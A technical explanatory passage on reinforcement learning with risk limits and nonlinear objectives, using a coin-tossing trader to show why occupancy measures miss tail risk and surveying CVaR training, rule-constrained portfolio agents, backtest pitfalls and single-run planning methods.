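Each day for ten days, a trader holds one of two positions. One loses nothing and the other loses 1 a day, perhaps because it includes insurance against a crash that never comes. Under the first policy, the trader tosses a coin on the first day and keeps the resulting position for all ten days. Under the second, the trader tosses the coin again every day.

On any given day, each policy holds the losing position with probability 1/2, so both have the same occupancy measure λ for any discount factor.

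| | One toss | Daily tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of losing 10 | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |
| Variance | 25 | 2.5 |
| Mean loss in the worst 10% of runs | 10 | 7.7 |

No limit on λ alone, linear or convex, can allow one of these policies and forbid the other, because λ does not capture how the days' losses are related. Each day's loss has a variance of 1/4 under both policies, which adds up to 2.5 over ten days. This is the total variance with daily tosses. With one toss, the losses also move together, so each of the 90 ordered pairs of different days adds another 1/4, or 22.5 in all.

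Risk measures for single days don't distinguish the two policies either. When days from many runs are pooled, the mean loss on the worst 10% of them is 1 under both policies. Penalising each day's squared deviation from the mean gives the same average penalty for both, because the squares add up to 2.5 on average under each policy.

Trained agents can have the same problem. *BCPPO* (2026) reports 175 training runs on simulated control tasks with a budget for the mean cost. In 18 of them, the final policy met the budget, but the CVaR of its cost exceeded it.

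### Putting the loss so far into the state

The trader who tosses once has to remember the result. If the state records the loss so far, it already contains the result from the second day on, because any loss above zero means the coin chose the losing position. The two policies then have different occupancy measures, because on the last morning the first trader has lost either 0 or 9, while the second has almost always lost an amount in between.

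Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, consider runs of fixed length in which each state-action pair has a fixed reward. They prove that for any policy, however much of the past it uses, some policy that depends only on the state, the time and the reward so far gives the total reward the same distribution. A designer who cares only about that distribution can therefore ignore the rest of the history.

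Enforcing a drawdown limit also requires tracking the portfolio's highest value so far. The trading method in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* enforces such a limit at every step, much like the quadrotor's supervisor. Each trade must preserve at least a set fraction of the remaining margin, which is the limit minus the current drawdown. With a limit of 20%, a drawdown of 10% and a fraction of one half, the drawdown may grow to at most 15% in the next step. The check uses a pessimistic forecast, the recent mean return minus a multiple of its standard deviation, so a crash worse than the forecast can still break the limit.

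Enlarging the state does not make all of these limits convex. Always holding the safe position has a variance of zero, and so does always holding the losing position. Choosing between them by coin toss is the one-toss policy, which has a variance of 25. A variance limit of 10 would allow both policies but not their mixture, so it is not convex, and the framework of Ying and colleagues does not cover it. CVaR limits can also be non-convex. If one policy always loses 7, and another loses 10 in 7% of runs and nothing otherwise, both have a mean loss of 7 in the worst 10% of runs. Choosing between them by coin toss raises that mean to 8.05.

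CVaR limits are easier to handle, though, because they break up into linear ones. With q as the fraction of worst runs, the formula that Chow and colleagues use is

CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[ max(Z − ν, 0) ] / q }

The minimum is at the value at risk, which is ν = 7 for the daily tosses with q = 0.1. The loss exceeds 7 by 0.066 on average, counting runs below 7 as zero. Dividing by q gives 0.66, so the CVaR is 7 + 0.66 = 7.66. For any fixed ν, the expression in brackets is a constant plus an expected cost incurred at the end of the run. This cost is linear in λ once the state includes the loss so far, so a designer could solve an ordinary constrained MDP for each value of ν and keep the best solution.

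### Training under a tail limit

Chow and colleagues instead adjust ν, the policy and a Lagrange multiplier μ together. Each round has four steps.

1. The program runs the current policy many times and adds up the cost of each run.
2. It raises ν if more than a fraction q of the runs cost more than ν, and lowers it if fewer do.
3. It makes the actions taken in expensive runs less likely. Runs that cost more than ν get an extra weight of μ/q times the excess.
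4. It updates μ as other primal-dual methods do, comparing the estimated CVaR with the limit.

The step sizes make ν change fastest and μ slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges, but only to a local optimum, which no small change can improve.

The method was tested on a problem in which a buyer has to purchase something within 20 steps. At each step the price doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves, and waiting costs 0.1. The limit on the mean cost in the worst 5% of runs was 3. The table also includes actor-critic methods, which learn to predict later costs while they train the policy. Under a limit, the policies these methods train can observe the cost so far.

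| Method | Mean cost | Mean cost in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no limit | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.33 | 2.15 |
| Actor-critic, limit on the chance of paying 3 or more | 1.82 | 4.01 |

Both CVaR methods stayed well within the limit, so their average costs were higher than necessary. The mean cost was 70% higher than without a limit for the policy gradient method, but only 19% higher for the actor-critic method, perhaps partly because its policy could react to the cost so far. In the last row, the policy had to keep the chance of a cost of 3 or more to at most 5%. It did, but its worst 5% of runs still cost 4.01 on average, because limiting the probability of a bad outcome doesn't limit how bad it can be.

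Tail limits also need a lot of data. *Return Capping* (2025) describes a standard version of CVaR training that updates the policy only on the worst share of runs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore puts the effective sample at a fraction q of the total, so 1,000 runs with q = 5% count as 50. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 simulated runs per round. Real markets provide far less data, as 21 years of prices contain only four non-overlapping five-year periods.

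### A portfolio with a rule book

In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) trained agents to divide money among ten funds that track shares, bonds, gold and silver. They used daily data from June 2005 to the end of 2020 for training and from January 2021 to May 2026 for testing. The agents had to follow six rules of the kind that clients agree with fund managers. The maximum holding in shares fell from 80% in a rising market to 50% in a falling one and 30% in a crisis, while the minimum in bonds rose from 10% to 25% and then 30%. A statistical model assigned each day to one of these three conditions.

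One agent used PPO to maximise return only. Another agent's reward included a penalty for breaking the rules. The new method adds a separate term to the training objective that increases with the probability that the agent's own choices satisfy the rules. The table below gives averages over five training runs for these agents. The Sharpe ratio is the mean return divided by its standard deviation, annualised.

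| Strategy | Days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Mean loss on worst 5% of days | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts in all ten funds | 7.2% | 70% | 0.88 | 1.74% | 20% |
| Equal amounts, adjusted to the rules | 0% | 58% | 0.80 | 1.69% | 21% |
| PPO, no rules | 96.2% | 116% | 0.76 | 3.08% | 32% |
| PPO with a penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 59% | 0.74 | 1.82% | 23% |
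| New method | 4.8% | 40% | 0.60 | 1.67% | 25% |

The new method learned most of the rules, but it still broke them on a quarter of the 97 crisis days, when the cap on shares matters most. Yıldız and colleagues report results for only one penalty weight, so the comparison does not show how a heavier penalty would have performed.

The simple allocator in the second row never broke a rule and had a higher Sharpe ratio than any agent in the study. It starts from equal amounts and adjusts them to fit the day's rules. Because the rules concern only the day's holdings, an investor can enforce them exactly by restricting the available actions, without a penalty or a nonlinear objective. Yıldız and colleagues accept that a real fund needs such a check, and present their agent as one that would rarely need correction.

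*Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2026) also found that this kind of correction works. A portfolio that followed a rule of buying three recent winners broke the paper's limits 23% of the time in 2019–2023 and fell 45% from its peak. Moving each allocation into the permitted range cut the breaches to 0.1%, though trading costs were still high. But correction needs sensible limits. *Beyond ESG Scores* (2026) restricts how much cash its agents may hold, because they could otherwise meet their environmental and social limits by leaving the stock market.

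The total return of the PPO agents without rules also varied widely across the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 54 percentage points, compared with 6 for the new method. Yıldız and colleagues point out that an investor trains and runs a system only once, so this spread is itself a risk.

### One history to test on

A backtest runs a new strategy on past prices, and only one price history exists. Over 5.4 years, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is more than 0.4, so the gap of 0.2 between the simple allocator and the new method could be luck. Strategies that hold the same funds tend to gain and lose together, though, which makes the gap less uncertain than if their returns were independent. Training five agents does not solve the problem, because all five are tested on the same price history.

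Maximum drawdown is even less reliable, because it comes from a single episode. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its main result, which rests on one price path. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026), the worst drawdown in ten yearly tests was 32.96% for the learned strategy and 33.03% for a classical one, a negligible difference.

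Researchers may also choose settings after seeing the test results. *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chose the trading frequency and cost assumption for its main results partly by the strategy's performance in the test period. Studies also often assume trading costs that are too low. Yıldız and colleagues set them to zero, and *Penalize the Common Trade* charges 0.1% per trade but ignores the gap between buying and selling prices and the effect of large trades on the market.

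Hedging studies have similar problems. A bank that has sold an option, such as the right to buy shares at a fixed price, trades other assets to offset changes in the option's value. *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for using simulated prices and for choosing rival strategies that largely or entirely ignore trading costs, both of which tend to favour the learned policy.

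Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026), in *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agent on simulated prices but also tested it on real S&P 500 options from 2019 to 2022, with trading costs. They compared it with two standard strategies: the Delta hedge, which trades only the index, and the Delta-Vega hedge, which also trades a second option to protect against changes in volatility. The Delta-Vega hedge and the agent both roughly halved the spread of profits and losses compared with the Delta hedge. The agent's spread was the smallest, at about the same cost as the Delta-Vega hedge. Its advantage was concentrated in periods of high volatility, so a few episodes may account for most of it. The agent has no explicit risk limit, but its objective trades off mean and variance.

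### Matching a target in every run

Nonlinear objectives have the same problem as risk limits. Suppose the trader should hold each position half the time. If p is the share of days in the losing position, a suitable objective is −2(p − 0.5)², similar to the one for the car that imitates an expert. Judged by λ, both coin-tossing policies get the maximum score of 0. But in any single run, the one-toss trader has a p of 0 or 1 and scores −0.5. The daily tosser scores −0.05 on average, and a trader who alternates between the positions scores 0 every time.

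Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) study this gap in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. Their first example is a trading strategy that an investor can use only once. Let d be the share of time spent in each state over the runs that actually happen. The usual convex problem maximises f(E[d]), the score of the average, while they maximise E[f(d)], the average of the scores. The two are equal if f is linear, and the second is never higher than the first if f is concave.

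More runs reduce the gap. If someone judges the one-toss trader on the pooled shares from n runs, the expected score is −0.5/n, so ten runs bring it to −0.05, the same as a single run of daily tosses. Mutti and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a designer who maximises the usual objective loses at most

4LT √( 2S log(4T/δ) / n )

where T is the length of a run, S the number of states and L a limit on how steep f is. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, but it is very loose. With ten steps, two states and δ = 0.05, it takes about 10,700 runs before the bound falls below the largest loss that is possible at all.

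They classify ordinary constrained MDPs as free of this gap. That is correct for a limit on expected cost, but it doesn't help an investor who needs the limit to hold in the run that actually happens. With a limit of 5, both coin-tossing traders comply on average, but the first exceeds the limit in half of all runs and the second in 38%.

The best policy for a single run may need a memory of what has happened so far, as the alternating trader's does. Mutti and colleagues compared such policies with the best policies for the usual objective in three tiny problems, with runs of 5 to 12 steps. In the exploration and imitation problems, the policies with memory reached the ideal result in every run, while the others sometimes fell short by chance. In the third problem, an investor chose between risky assets and treasury bills to maximise the CVaR of the return. The policy with memory again did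 better, because it could respond to earlier gains and losses.

### When the gap disappears

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the gap can remain even if runs go on forever, contrary to what Mutti and colleagues suggested. With discounting, early steps keep most of the weight however long the run lasts. If the daily tosser continues forever, the expected score in a single run is −0.026 with γ = 0.9 and −0.0025 with γ = 0.99. The one-toss trader scores −0.5 in both cases.

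They also prove a lower bound on the gap for objectives that curve by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The gap is at least proportional to the variance of the shares of time across runs, divided by the number of runs. For the coin-tossing traders, the gap equals this bound.

Without discounting, the result depends on whether different runs can get trapped in different groups of states. If every fixed deterministic policy leads to a single group of states that the agent keeps revisiting, the long-run shares are the same in every run. The gap then disappears for any continuous, bounded objective, provided the policy does not change over time. If there are several such groups, the gap can remain. In one example, the agent's first move takes it to one of two states, where it stays forever, like the one-toss trader. When they added a small chance of moving from any state to any other, the gap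 disappeared without discounting but remained with it.

If the one-toss trader has a 0.1% chance each day of tossing again, the shares even out in the long run. But the expected score takes about 19,000 trading days, or 75 years, to reach the −0.05 that the daily tosser gets in ten days.

The results on many runs also assume that the runs are independent. This can be nearly true for a tax department with thousands of unrelated debtors, but not for a fund manager who uses one policy for 1,000 clients, because a market crash would affect all the clients at once.

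### Planning for a single run

*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives a method for finding policies that do well in a single run. The method adds to the state a record of the discounted time spent so far in each state-action pair. The agent receives a reward only at the final step, equal to the objective's value for the completed run. The result is an ordinary MDP, so a cumulative reward can express a nonlinear goal for a single run if the state records enough of the past. Stopping after H steps adds an error of at most 8Lγᴴ, which is about 0.0002L for a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and H = 100.

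The difficulty is the number of states, since every possible history becomes a separate one. Santos and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even for smooth convex objectives, so they don't compute a full policy. At each step, their program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current state and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. It then takes the best action it has found, observes the result and searches again.

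In the tests, the planner ran 4,000 simulations per step, with ten runs of each task. The table shows four of the nine comparisons; lower scores are better.

| Task | Random actions | Best policy for the usual objective | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a frozen lake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploring with the mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitating an expert mountain-car driver | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
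| Imitating an expert taxi driver | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The planner did best in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the taxi task. These are small test problems, and the record of time spent may become too large with many states and actions. The planner also needs a simulator to try out possible futures. An exact simulator exists for a frozen lake on a grid, but an investor would have to use a model of the market, and the accuracy of that model would limit the quality of the plan.
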